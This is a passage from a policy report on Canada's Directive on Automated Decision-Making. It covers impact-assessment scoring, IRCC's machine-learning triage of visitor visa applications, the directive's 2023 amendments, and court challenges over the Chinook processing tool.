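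The largest changes were in the questions about technology. Version 0.10.0 had one question about the system, worth no points, and two about the algorithm, worth six points. The current version has nine questions on each, worth a total of 32 points. In the 2024 draft, TBS proposed new questions on whether the system keeps learning as people use it, whether it considers protected characteristics such as race, and whether the department has checked for proxies (variables that can stand in for those characteristics). The impact section still has 20 questions, but its maximum has risen from 42 to 52 points. Its share of the raw impact score has fallen from 33% to 31% because the total rose faster.

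According to Kaye, when TBS adds a question, it assigns points by judging the question's significance relative to the others, and adjusts the scoring. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. TBS also added questions about personal and de-identified information over the years. In effect, the weights reflect officials' judgment about which risks matter more. Kaye cautions that a numerical rating can create its own risks if people misread it or if it oversimplifies a complex legal idea, especially where guidance is limited.

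Each new question raises the maximum score, so a system that gets few points from new questions ends up with a lower percentage and possibly a lower level. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an earlier employment insurance system, completed under version 0.9.1, gives a raw score of 27 and Level II. The department's later system had a raw score of 30 under version 0.10.0 but was at Level I. Both systems used machine learning to sort old claims by whether a recalculation was likely to change the benefit, and neither score had a deduction. Level II starts above 25%, so the maximum in version 0.9.1 must have been below 108.

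The second system therefore had more risk points but fewer obligations. The human decision rule did not apply to either system, but the same thing could happen at the boundary between Levels II and III. A raw score of 64 was in Level III when the maximum was 126 but is now well within Level II. A system with that score would need at least 21 more points from the new questions and revised weights to stay in Level III.

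The two assessments also differ on whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The department answered yes for the first system, which added three points, and no for the second. The same analyst completed both. Public attention may have faded in the meantime, but the question does not define "intense", and either answer could be defensible.

### Criticism of the questions

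Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) criticize the subjectivity of such questions, among other problems, in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*. They examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool for analyzing employee reviews. The assessment began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, that left no room for elaboration. They found little about how the designers expected the system to work or why it might go wrong, and the questions about safeguards mostly established whether a process existed. They concluded that the assessment might function mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp".

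TBS has since dealt with some of this in its 2024 draft, which has departments describe the model, explain each of their impact ratings and report whether the system performs differently for different groups. Asking for more explanation doesn't guarantee better explanations, however. In the second employment insurance assessment, the department answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing its backlog. Two of those questions were about why the system would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A smaller backlog may be good for claimants, but it doesn't explain why the system would have little effect on their rights. The assessment still produced a valid score because only the multiple-choice ratings counted.

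Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested how people use such questionnaires. During an 80-minute online class in March 2023, 38 students in a university AI ethics course worked in teams of three or four, each completing one of three assessments. Twelve students used the Canadian AIA, version 0.10.0, and the others used one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or one from Microsoft. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Half the class assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed a version that would conduct job interviews. The students answered the same questions about risk before and after the exercise.

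Half of all the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Among those who used the Canadian AIA, the average rating for how much responsibility machine learning experts bear rose from 3.83 to 4.25 out of 5, the largest increase of the three groups. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the AIA's detailed questions about safeguards might explain this. The same students' concern about generative AI hardly changed, rising from 4.08 to 4.17. The group had 12 students and the study did not test for statistical significance, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The students never built a system, so the study could not show whether an assessment leads to a better one.

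Their comments are more useful for judging the questionnaire. Several didn't understand how the Canadian AIA calculated its scores. One wanted to go back over a draft to see which other choices would lower the score, which is a sensible way to improve a design but could also be used to game the result. Another noticed that a department could get credit for having an internal procedure without showing what it involved. The paper itself gives the numbers of questions, 51 and 34, as the maximum scores. The GitHub issue about the level boundaries arose from similar confusion, because the tool showed scores as points while TBS's guidance gave the levels as percentages.

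Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot also found that the Canadian questions fitted it poorly, because the students had to name the decision the system would be used for. This is less of a problem for departments, which complete an AIA only when they have a particular kind of decision in mind. But a department that buys one general-purpose model for several programs has to answer the impact questions separately for each use, since the same model could summarize fishing licence applications in one office and disability benefit applications in another.

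## Automated triage of visa applications, 2018 to 2026

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more AIAs than any other federal department, and the public record of its visitor visa system is unusually full. Since 2018, IRCC has used software to sort applications for these visas, officially called temporary resident visas, and to do part of the work on the easiest ones.

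IRCC piloted the system on applications from China in 2017 and put it into regular use for them in 2018, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's summary of internal records. It extended the system to India the same year. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) found that the two countries together accounted for about 52% of visitor visa applications in 2018. Nalbandian relied partly on interviews with officials, although 89% of the 198 people she approached declined to take part. IRCC chose visitor visas because volumes were rising, many cases were simple, the data were well structured, and it considered the stakes lower than in permanent residence, though Nalbandian notes that they are not low for someone trying to reach a dying relative.

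In January 2022, IRCC updated the Chinese and Indian models and added a third for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026). IRCC (2022) announced that the system had by then sorted more than a million applications. The original system was exempt from the directive because it predated the April 2020 cut-off, but the expansion to new clients ended that exemption. IRCC published its AIA on 21 January 2022, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. It announced the expansion three days later.

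### How past decisions became rules

An applicant for a visitor visa must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility covers the requirements of the visa, including whether the applicant will leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers security, criminality, health, finances and misrepresentation. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse it, and it does not decide admissibility.

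The triage system applies two sets of rules. Officers wrote the first set to pick out applications that need their attention, such as those with signs of criminality or from children travelling alone, who need a consent letter. For China, IRCC's Beijing office based these rules on statistics, industry trends and historical data. Machine learning produced the second set, called model rules, from past applications and their outcomes.

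The software learns by building a decision tree, which splits applications into smaller and smaller groups, using one characteristic of the applicant at a time. According to Meurrens Law, it tests millions of combinations of characteristics and keeps those that reliably go with the same outcome. For example, if officers had approved 995 of 1,000 past applicants who had visited Canada in the previous ten years and had no adverse information on file, those characteristics could become a rule for approving eligibility. If officers had refused 400 of 1,000 applicants in another group, a rule could send similar applications for closer examination.

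IRCC keeps the rules secret because it believes that publishing them would help fraudsters. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis, describes access-to-information requests that revealed some details. The China model had five rules for identifying routine applications and 159 for sorting the rest. IRCC wanted a 99% approval rate among the routine applications and built the China model's highest tier around a 40% refusal rate.

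The first models were trained on applications made between 2015 and 2017. Nalbandian describes these as approved applications, but the data must have included refusals too, since a 2018 peer review discusses how IRCC handled them.

The system does not change its own rules. Lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review each rule before IRCC uses it, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. This is why IRCC can call its tools rules-based even though it used machine learning to find many of the rules.

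Nalbandian reports that a director general, a senior manager, also approved the officers' rules and so became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issued. This partly addresses Scassa's objection about sub-delegation, because an authorized official is accountable for each approval, although that official approved only the rules and did not read the applications. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act also authorizes IRCC to use automated systems to make decisions.

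### Which steps have no officer

The officers' rules come first. Applications that they don't pick out go to the model, which places each one in one of three tiers:

| Route | Who decides eligibility? | Who checks admissibility and makes the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out by the officers' rules | Officer | Officer |
| Tier 1, routine | Software, which can only approve | Officer |
| Tier 2, medium complexity | Officer | Officer |
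| Tier 3, high complexity | Officer | Officer |

Only an officer can refuse a visa, and the software cannot recommend refusing an application in Tier 2 or 3. An officer can refuse a Tier 1 applicant as inadmissible or after overturning the software's finding on eligibility.

In practice, officers had little reason to overturn the software's finding on eligibility. Nalbandian reports that they were instructed not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless relevant information came up during the admissibility check or when they verified the passport. An officer who approved a routine visa had therefore examined admissibility but had mostly accepted the software's finding on eligibility. Nalbandian worries that the instruction makes officers complacent. The instruction also accounts for most of the time saved, because officers usually do not have to assess eligibility again.

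IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says the software makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. The figure covers one stage of processing, not the total time applicants wait.

To check the software, IRCC sent 10% of each day's Tier 1 applications to officers for a full review without telling them that the software had already approved eligibility. Up to 19 February 2020, officers agreed with the software 99% of the time. The test was well designed because officers could not simply copy the software's decision. But it covered only Tier 1, so it could not identify applicants whom the software had wrongly kept out of the fast route. It also used officers' judgment as the standard, so it could not detect any bias that officers and the software shared.

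### Why the system is at Level II

IRCC's AIA placed the visa system at Level II. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the assessment and reports many of its answers, but not its point totals.

A similar IRCC system shows how such answers become points. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for work permit applications made inside Canada, which include extensions and permits for recent graduates, gives a raw impact score of 52 out of 126. These tools also approve eligibility in routine cases and leave refusals to officers, but IRCC staff wrote all their rules without machine learning. The points came from these answers:

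| Area | Points | Answers that added most |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | Very high stakes (4), public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3), service delays without the system (2) |
| Decision | 1 | Immigration services, entered under "other" |
| Impact | 20 | Judgment or discretion (4), built by a different part of the department from the one using it (4) |
| Data | 22 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), connections to other IT systems (4) |

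IRCC answered that the stakes of work permit decisions were very high, but rated the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact". The department reasoned that the tools could only approve eligibility, so they could not harm anyone. Each of the five ratings added one point, and the system would have reached Level III with 12 more points. It had 35 of 46 mitigation points, two short of the 15% deduction, which would not have changed its level.

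IRCC gave several similar answers for visitor visas. Using personal information and several data sources raised the score, but IRCC's answer that the algorithm was not difficult to explain kept it down. According to Tao, IRCC also answered that applicants were not particularly vulnerable. It rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the software only sorted applications and made positive findings, and its rules followed the legislation. For mitigation, IRCC listed bias tests, audit trails, a log of overrides, and consultations with academics, immigration lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner's office. Das and colleagues found that many of the supporting documents were not public.

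The low impact rating depends on what IRCC counts as the decision. The software's finding that someone is eligible almost always benefits that person, but if the decision is the visa decision to which the software contributes, a refusal can keep someone from a job, a birth or a funeral. Tao adds that some people need a visitor visa to reach Canada and claim refugee protection. IRCC reasonably argues that officers would still refuse some people without the software. But the software also determines who gets the quick route, so the assessment should include the effects of being left out of it, even if an officer eventually approves the visa.

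The directive does not require a human to make the final decision at Level II, but IRCC has chosen to have an officer make it for visitor visas. The department has also chosen to ban automated refusals in all its systems.

Some other IRCC systems can approve applications without an officer. For some emergency travel applications from Ukrainians, a system approved eligibility, recorded admissibility and made the final approval, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Tao found that IRCC had given that system the same impact level. Electronic travel authorizations, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying, can also be approved without an officer. IRCC developed the system for these authorizations before AIAs were mandatory.

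### What the National Research Council reviewed

In 2018, before IRCC launched the first model, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the model's methodology. According to Das and colleagues, the reviewers examined the choice of a decision tree, the training and testing design, the sampling of past applications, and the SPSS statistical software, which they found stable but not very flexible.

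Refusals made up a relatively small share of past decisions, which complicated training. If officers had approved 90 of every 100 applicants, a model that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time without identifying any refusals. IRCC used under-sampling, which leaves out some of the more common cases during training so that the rarer ones count for more.

The NRC called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the transparency of decision trees. It supported retraining the models every three months and recommended that IRCC monitor the retraining parameters. It also suggested trying more complex methods, including neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. IRCC kept the single decision tree because the alternatives were harder to explain, a sensible choice for a system whose rules lawyers and officers have to check. An official involved in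 the project told Nalbandian that the department had found that less transparent models performed only slightly better.

The review was favourable, but it mainly covered how IRCC built the model. The reviewers didn't evaluate how officers made decisions after the sorting. On the page hosting the review, the Government of Canada notes that the review predates the directive and does not cover all of its considerations. The review also came more than three years before IRCC added the model for the rest of the world, so it could not have tested how that model treated applicants from different countries.

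Nalbandian objects that the NRC and IRCC belong to the same government, and recommends a reviewer with no stake in the project's success. The directive, however, accepts government experts at Level II. The delay in publishing the 2018 review is harder to defend. According to Tao, IRCC released it only in January 2025, so for three years the public could read the AIA but not the expert report on the model.

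### Can sorting influence the officer?

IRCC says in the AIA that officers don't know the triage rules and receive no information about the system's analysis. If this works as described, officers cannot defer to the system's risk assessment because they don't see it.

Tao points out that an officer whom IRCC asks to assess eligibility can still guess that the software did not approve it. The blind quality checks only slightly weaken this inference. Suppose the model puts 300 of 1,000 applications in Tier 1 and IRCC sends 30 of those for a full review. Officers then assess eligibility in 730 applications, 4% of which came from Tier 1, so the guess would be right 96% of the time.

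How much this matters depends on what officers think the tiers mean. IRCC describes them as levels of complexity, and a complex application can still deserve approval. But a tier built around a 40% refusal rate is also a prediction that officers will refuse many of the people in it. Officers who know this might look harder for a reason to refuse. IRCC says it teaches officers that an application without automatic approval should not necessarily be refused.

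The department handles the same problem differently for in-Canada work permits, where officers receive a spreadsheet showing each application's triage result. IRCC presents the result neutrally, tells officers in the manual that the groups do not indicate a client's risk, and trains them not to let the result affect their decisions. Hiding the result is probably the stronger safeguard, because officers can fail to follow an instruction without noticing.

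According to its *Using technology responsibly*, IRCC also reviews how its tools display information and carries out Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for assessing effects on different groups. These checks could reveal some problems, but they don't measure whether the tier changes an officer's decision. Comparing refusal rates between tiers wouldn't show this either, because the model is designed to put weaker applications in the higher tiers. IRCC could find out by sending a random selection of Tier 2 applications through the Tier 3 process and comparing the decisions with those on similar applications that stayed in Tier 2.

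Sorting can also disadvantage applicants without influencing any officer. Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, warned the House of Commons immigration committee in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (2022) that the model learns from decisions that may be biased. The submission cited a report in which IRCC employees described internal references to certain African nations as "the dirty 30". If officers had refused too many good applicants from one country, fewer applicants from that country would match a Tier 1 rule. Those who did not match would get a full review and perhaps wait longer, even if today's officers treated them fairly.

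Bellissimo was also concerned that IRCC retrains the model with information about visitors who broke the conditions of their stay. This information could correct past mistakes because it shows what happened after an approval, but it cannot show whether applicants IRCC refused would have complied.

IRCC's 2026 AI strategy has a category called "Program AI" for tools used in case processing, including those that route applications. Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argues that such tools can influence how a decision is reached even when a human signs it, and sees some recognition of this in the strategy. IRCC still does not require an AIA for a tool that assigns applications to officers unless the tool also recommends or makes a decision about a client. It lists the AIA for visitor visa sorting as completed because the sorting tool is part of a system that also approves eligibility.

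### What applicants discuss

Das and colleagues compared IRCC's account of the system with what applicants wrote online. They coded the AIA and the NRC review under three headings: bureaucratic processes, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. Then, on 23 September 2025, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada. The oldest post was from June 2021.

Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. Three topics were specifically about visitor visas: reasons for refusal, processing times, and when or how to apply. These made up about 5% of the collection, or roughly 160 posts. The researchers read these posts closely and found three differences, which they call asymmetries, between the official account and applicants' experience.

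The first is epistemic, meaning it concerns knowledge. IRCC and the NRC can inspect the decision tree, but applicants try to work out the criteria from other people's results. The paper takes its title from a post in which someone asked "Is this not enough?" after a friend was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter called their finances insufficient.

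The second asymmetry is that IRCC describes a uniform process, while applicants ask whether their nationality, a US visa or the place where they apply will affect the result. For instance, an Afghan living in Kuwait listed past trips and asked whether to apply alone or with family. Das and colleagues found that the AIA addressed bias testing by gender but did not substantially address nationality or financial means.

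Das and colleagues call the third asymmetry temporal-relational, because waiting affects people's plans and families. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. An AIA that described the impact as moderate and reversible hardly fits her situation. The researchers also argue that the system mainly benefits people whose cases were already easy. IRCC responds that automation frees officers to work on complex cases, but its 87% figure covers only the simple ones.

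These Reddit posts are good evidence of what some applicants don't understand and of harms that an AIA can miss, but they cannot show how common those experiences are. People who post on Reddit may have had more trouble than other applicants, and Das and colleagues could not retrieve posts that users had deleted. They acknowledge that the posts do not represent public opinion.

The posts also cannot show what the software did, because the writers didn't know their tier and the researchers had no case files to check it against. A long wait could come from the sorting, a staff shortage or a security check. Questions about nationality show that applicants suspect it matters, but measuring its effect would require outcomes for comparable applicants from different countries. Officers also refused people for insufficient funds before the system existed. Publishing every model rule would not tell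 applicants how much money will satisfy a particular officer.

In July 2026, New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reported IRCC's response. The department said officers assess everyone fairly regardless of country of origin, humans oversee its tools, and refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, replied that applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage classification. The records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role in their case.

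## The 2023 revision

TBS amended the directive on 25 April 2023, about a year after it began consulting on the changes. The amendments extended the directive to decisions about federal employees, required departments to publish more before launching a system, and specified what an explanation must contain, but they did not change the human decision rule.

The changes came out of the directive's third review. The first review, in 2020–21, had clarified existing requirements, and the second, in 2021–22, had led to guidance, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's (TBS) *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In spring 2022, Bitar and colleagues wrote a report for the third review that gave their team's views, not official policy. TBS then consulted in two phases, receiving 20 submissions between April and July 2022 and 17 in writing between September and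 November. Most respondents agreed with or had no objection to each recommendation. However, well over half of the participants in each phase came from the federal government, so the support came largely from the institutions that the directive regulates.

### Decisions about federal employees

Until 2023, the directive covered only services for clients outside the government, so it did not apply when a department used software in hiring, promotion or security screening. Bitar and colleagues considered this a key problem, partly because of media reports about a recruitment campaign to diversify the senior public service. The campaign had used automated systems to shortlist candidates based on behavioural assessments and match them with vacancies. They also cited Amazon's experimental hiring software, which had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés to favour male applicants.

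TBS extended the directive by deleting the section that limited it to external services. The 2023 text applies to any system that makes an administrative decision "or a related assessment" about a client. It doesn't mention hiring or internal services, so a manager who reads only the directive could easily miss the change. TBS had proposed a definition of "internal service" during the consultation but dropped it.

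Bitar and colleagues had wanted the directive to cover systems that "support" a decision, but some respondents thought the word could greatly expand the directive's scope. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) report on the first phase, TBS responded with the phrase "related assessment", choosing "assessment" as a clearer threshold, and promised guidance with examples.

Respondents also pointed out that the impact levels did not account for workplace risks. TBS first proposed adding the "equality, dignity, and autonomy of federal public servants" to the effects that departments assess. After the second phase, it added privacy and replaced "federal public servants" with "individuals", so the addition also covers people outside government, such as visa applicants and benefit claimants.

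### Publication before launch

The 2021 text required departments to publish their AIAs but did not set a deadline, and Bitar and colleagues found that some had published them only after the system was in use. Peer review could also take place after a system had started making decisions. Under the 2023 text, departments must publish both the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. They must also review the AIA on a schedule, whereas before they had to update it only when the system's functions or scope changed.

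Bitar and colleagues had proposed publishing only a plain-language summary of the peer review, because a full review could reveal trade secrets or classified information. Some respondents wanted full publication by default. TBS agreed that departments should publish the full review where they can, but the adopted text lets them publish either the review or a summary. It also doesn't require the reviewers to write or approve the summary, so a department could give the main criticisms less prominence than the reviewers did.

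TBS also wanted the AIA to show why a department was automating. A federal briefing had reported more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20, and Bitar and colleagues thought departments had not always shown a clear need for the technology. In the new questions, TBS asked what clients needed and whether the department had considered doing the work without automation. After the second phase, it also proposed a question about trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's objectives.

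### Bias in the model and effects on different groups

The 2021 text required departments to test a system's data for unintended bias, but not the model that processes the data. A hiring model could use accurate employment records and still disadvantage mothers if its designers treated every gap in employment as a weakness. Departments already had to monitor results, which might reveal the problem, but only after the system had rejected people. The 2023 text requires a process for testing both the data and the model before launch.

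The revised directive does not define bias or set a limit on how much is acceptable. Respondents had asked for guidance that distinguished statistical bias from bias in the human rights sense. TBS promised guidelines and said it would adopt the definition in the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act if Parliament passed the bill.

The requirement for Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA+) also came from the first phase of consultation. The AIA already included a question about whether a department had done this analysis, but only for the system's data. The new requirement covers the data, the system and the decision, along with any measures to reduce the risks found. It applies from Level II upward, because TBS thought the results were unlikely to be significant at Level I.

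TBS originally proposed that departments do the analysis while developing a system. Respondents objected that this would miss systems already in use, so TBS changed the wording to "development or modification". Even so, a department that never modifies an older system may never have to do the analysis.

Bitar and colleagues also found that the directive had rules for the data that goes into a system but few for the data it produces, such as scores and recommendations. This output can also be personal information. Under the 2023 text, departments must be able to trace both kinds of data, protect them, and keep or dispose of them lawfully.

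### What an explanation must contain

The 2021 text required a "meaningful explanation" but did not define the term, so departments could interpret it generously or narrowly. Some asked TBS for advice case by case. Bitar and colleagues based their solution on France's 2016 Digital Republic Act and a later decree that listed what an explanation of an automated decision must include.

From Level II upward, the 2023 text requires departments to give clients this information in plain language when they refuse a benefit or service or take regulatory action:

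- the system's role in the decision
- the training data and the client's data, and where they came from
- the criteria for evaluating the client's data
- the system's output and how to interpret it
- the reasons for the decision, including the main factors
- any relevant options for recourse

The last two items came from respondents. The original proposal covered how the software worked but not why the department had reached its decision.

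The list could help Nora, whose benefit claim failed because the software misread her doctor's letter. Under the old text, the department might have told her only that her relative did not need substantial care. The new text also requires it to tell her that software assessed the claim, which data the software used and what result it produced. If she learns that the software classified her relative's needs as "occasional" based on the letter, she can check that against what the doctor wrote.

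Respondents also suggested that explanations cover human oversight, but TBS did not make this a separate item. At Level III, a department therefore has to explain what the software did but not whether the officer checked it. Departments still have to give individual clients an explanation only for a refusal or regulatory action, so the amendments did not address Daly's concern about biased approvals.

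### Other objections and how TBS responded

The two consultation reports, from the first phase and from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's second, record several other objections:

| Objection | TBS response |
|---|---|
| "Clients" is the wrong word for the people government serves, and removing "Canadians" could overlook those affected indirectly | Kept "clients" and added "Canadian society" to the directive's objective |
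| New AIA questions could be hard to use and produce inconsistent answers | Simplified the questions and promised line-by-line guidance |
| The public cannot tell whether departments comply, and there should be external oversight | Promised to check transparency through its existing assessments of departmental management and to write guidance on monitoring and reporting |
| An external body should handle complaints about automated decisions | Considered this outside its mandate |
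| There should be a public register of automated systems | Left this for future reviews |
| The government consults inconsistently on reviews and AIAs | Added groups to the AIA's consultation list, including Indigenous groups, and promised a standard process for reviews |
| The directive needs stronger links to privacy law | Added privacy to the impact levels and the new data rules |
| The AIA's proposed question about "significant risks" for people with disabilities does not fit accessibility law | Changed the question to whether the system creates or worsens barriers |

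TBS was more willing to change wording and write guidance than to accept outside supervision. It kept some of its promises on guidance. By the winter of 2024–25, it had produced guides to scope, peer review and the AIA, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Its guide to reporting on a system's effectiveness and efficiency was still "upcoming", although the directive had required departments to publish that information since at least the 2021 edition.

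### Transition dates and two-yearly reviews

Some respondents warned that new requirements could disrupt projects already under way, so TBS allowed a transition period. In the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Chief Information Officer Catherine Luelo gave departments these deadlines:

| System | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developed or procured from 25 April 2023 | 25 October 2023 |
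| Already existing on that date | 25 April 2024 |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that the directive gives existing systems an extra year to meet only five requirements: explanation, bias testing, data governance, peer review and GBA+. This limit makes sense for a benefit system that already had to follow the other rules, but less sense for hiring software that a department bought in 2021, because every requirement was new to that system. Luelo's message gave existing systems until April 2024 to comply with "new measures", which could be read to include all the requirements, but the directive's wording is narrower.

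IRCC's visitor visa system was also an existing system, and IRCC released the peer review of its model about nine months after the April 2024 deadline.

TBS also reduced the required reviews of the directive from every six months to every two years. The amendments from the first review had taken more than 18 months to finalize, and federal use of AI had changed significantly in the meantime. Bitar and colleagues added that constant reviews left their team less time to help departments comply, and that frequent changes made the rules less predictable. The Chief Information Officer can still request an earlier review. Without such a request, an issue that TBS postponed in 2023 could wait until 2025.

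### The human decision rule before and after

In its 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) kept the 2021 rule that only systems at Levels III and IV need intervention points and a final decision by a human. The general requirement moved from section 6.3.9 to section 6.3.11, and the other changes to the rule were minor details of wording, capitalization and punctuation. The training requirements stayed the same. TBS did not add a minimum time per case, a list of what officers must be able to see, or a requirement to count overrides.

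The revision did, however, extend the rule to more decisions. If a department's promotion software is at Level III, a human now has to make the final decision about each candidate. Before 2023, the directive did not apply to that software.

The review also found a problem in the AIA that could have undermined the rule. In its fall 2022 consultation paper, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) acknowledged that two questions "falsely associate partial automation with a higher level of risk than full automation". A department could therefore have reported a higher risk by keeping an officer involved than by letting the software decide alone. Near the boundary between Levels II and III, removing the officer might have helped keep a system at Level II, which did not require one. TBS proposed replacing the two questions with one about whether automation was full or partial, and adding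 another about whether the software would do assessments that no human would otherwise do.

### What the review asked about human involvement

Besides their general warning about automation bias, Bitar and colleagues wrote that having a human decide would not necessarily remove the risks of hiring software, because its output could distort that person's judgment. Yet they did not list human involvement among the issues for action, and none of their 11 recommendations dealt with it. TBS later added a twelfth recommendation, on GBA+.

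Both the fall consultation paper and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS)'s spring one used the human decision rule in an annex to show how requirements rise with the impact level. TBS asked five general questions, including whether the review had missed any critical issues and what the next review should prioritize, but it did not specifically ask whether the rule worked.

In the second phase, some respondents suggested stronger human oversight, particularly at low impact levels, and a way for clients to request a service without automation. TBS listed both ideas for future consideration. Respondents worried about public service jobs also stressed the need for human oversight when automation affects employees. TBS promised to work with the government's human resources office and to add unions to the AIA's consultation list, but neither step requires a human decision at Levels I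 and II.

TBS had some reason to wait, since departments had published only five AIAs when the review began. But the first phase of consultation drew heavily on departments that were already running automated systems. TBS could have asked them how long officers spent on each case and how often officers disagreed with the software. It could also have required departments to start recording overrides in 2023, which would have given the next review some evidence on whether officers were exercising their own judgment.

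## Does a human final decision protect people? Court cases and research

Much of the evidence on what officers do when software prepares a file comes from lawsuits over Chinook, a tool that IRCC piloted in 2018 and launched in 2019. Officers use it to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. IRCC says an officer makes the final decision on every application, so these lawsuits test how much protection a human final decision offers.

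### How Chinook works

IRCC keeps applications in its Global Case Management System (GCMS), where an officer has to move between several screens to read one file. Chinook copies information from GCMS into a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet. The Federal Court described two Chinook modules in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Module 3 puts details such as age and marital status into columns, and officers can open the application documents while using it. Officers make the decision in Module 4, where they can choose pre-written reasons for refusal and adapt them to the applicant.

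The spreadsheet also has room for working notes, which a user manual compares to post-it notes, and for "risk indicators", which alert officers to trends that concern IRCC. Officers record the decision and final reasons in GCMS, and IRCC deletes the spreadsheet material every day.

IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) reports that a sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18–30%. IRCC attributed this partly to fewer delays on slow connections and partly to "shorter review time per application". It also said that Chinook does not make reviews less thorough. Reviews could be shorter and still as thorough if officers had been losing time waiting for slow screens, but the published figure doesn't separate that time from time spent reading documents.

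### What lawyers object to

Mach (2026) recounts in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers* that most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in July 2021. IRCC had refused a study permit to Abigail Ocran, who argued in court that the reasons were contradictory and read as if no human had written them. IRCC official Andie DaPonte then disclosed in an affidavit that officers had used Chinook on her application. Mach writes that the tool reduced pages of documents to a few lines, so officers were not basing their decisions on a complete review. IRCC disputes this.

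The lawyers' evidence comes mainly from the refusals their clients received. Will Tao told The Logic that clients were arriving with templated letters that read as if nobody had looked at their documents. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who has represented several hundred applicants, told Mach that people who send in very complete applications get generic refusals unrelated to their evidence. She blames both the technology and pressure on officers to work faster.

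Mario Bellissimo gave Daily Hive a more specific example, in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because an officer could have read the file first and then entered the decision and the reasons together. Lawyers also mostly see people whose applications have failed, and an officer in a hurry can write a generic refusal without software. Their accounts justify an investigation, but they cannot show how often officers skipped the documents or whether Chinook made this more common.

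### Does the directive cover Chinook?

IRCC publicly defends Chinook by saying that it does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. The first point makes little difference, because the directive is not limited to AI. IRCC itself now says in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) that it completes AIAs for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, "whether these systems use AI or not". The same document calls Chinook a processing aid.

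The second point was stronger before 2023, when the directive referred only to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. Since then it has also covered related assessments, and the Government of Canada's scope guide includes systems that present an officer with information from multiple sources. The directive still excludes clerical tasks.

IRCC could reasonably argue that copying fields from one database into columns is clerical. That argument is stronger for Module 3 than for Module 4, where a prewritten refusal can influence which reasons an officer gives and perhaps which result is easiest to reach. Risk indicators also direct an officer's attention to particular concerns, even though officers, not Chinook, create them. Overall, Chinook seems more to assist judgment than merely to display data.

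The start date helps IRCC more, because Chinook was in use before April 2020 and the directive does not cover it unless IRCC has significantly modified it since. IRCC said in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) that it was moving the tool from Excel to the cloud. The scope guide exempts an "as-is" move to cloud hosting, so whether the directive covers the new version depends on what else IRCC changed when it rebuilt the tool.

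IRCC also said in that document that it was preparing an AIA and a Gender-based Analysis Plus for Chinook, after recommendations from the House of Commons immigration committee. It expected to finish them in fall 2023, although the document dates from February 2024. In 2022, the department had said officers reviewed "all client-submitted information", but by 2024 it had dropped the word "all". This may have been routine editing, but whether officers read everything was the main point in dispute.

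Applying the Directive to Chinook would hardly change who decides, since officers already make the final decision, but it would add other safeguards. IRCC would have to publish an AIA and, at Level II and above, tell refused applicants what role the tool played. It would also have to keep the tool's output traceable, which would be difficult if IRCC deleted the spreadsheets every day.

### What judges test

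A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was lawful. The judge does not decide whether the applicant deserves a visa. The two main grounds are reasonableness and procedural fairness.

Judges assess reasonableness under the Supreme Court's 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, which requires the officer's reasoning to be coherent and to justify the result in light of the facts and the law. They reweigh the evidence only in exceptional circumstances, and they presume that the officer considered all of it. Judges assess procedural fairness by asking whether the process was fair in the circumstances. Work permit applicants are owed relatively little procedural fairness, because they have no unqualified right to enter Canada and can usually apply again. An applicant who wins normally gets a new decision from a different officer, which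 may be another refusal.

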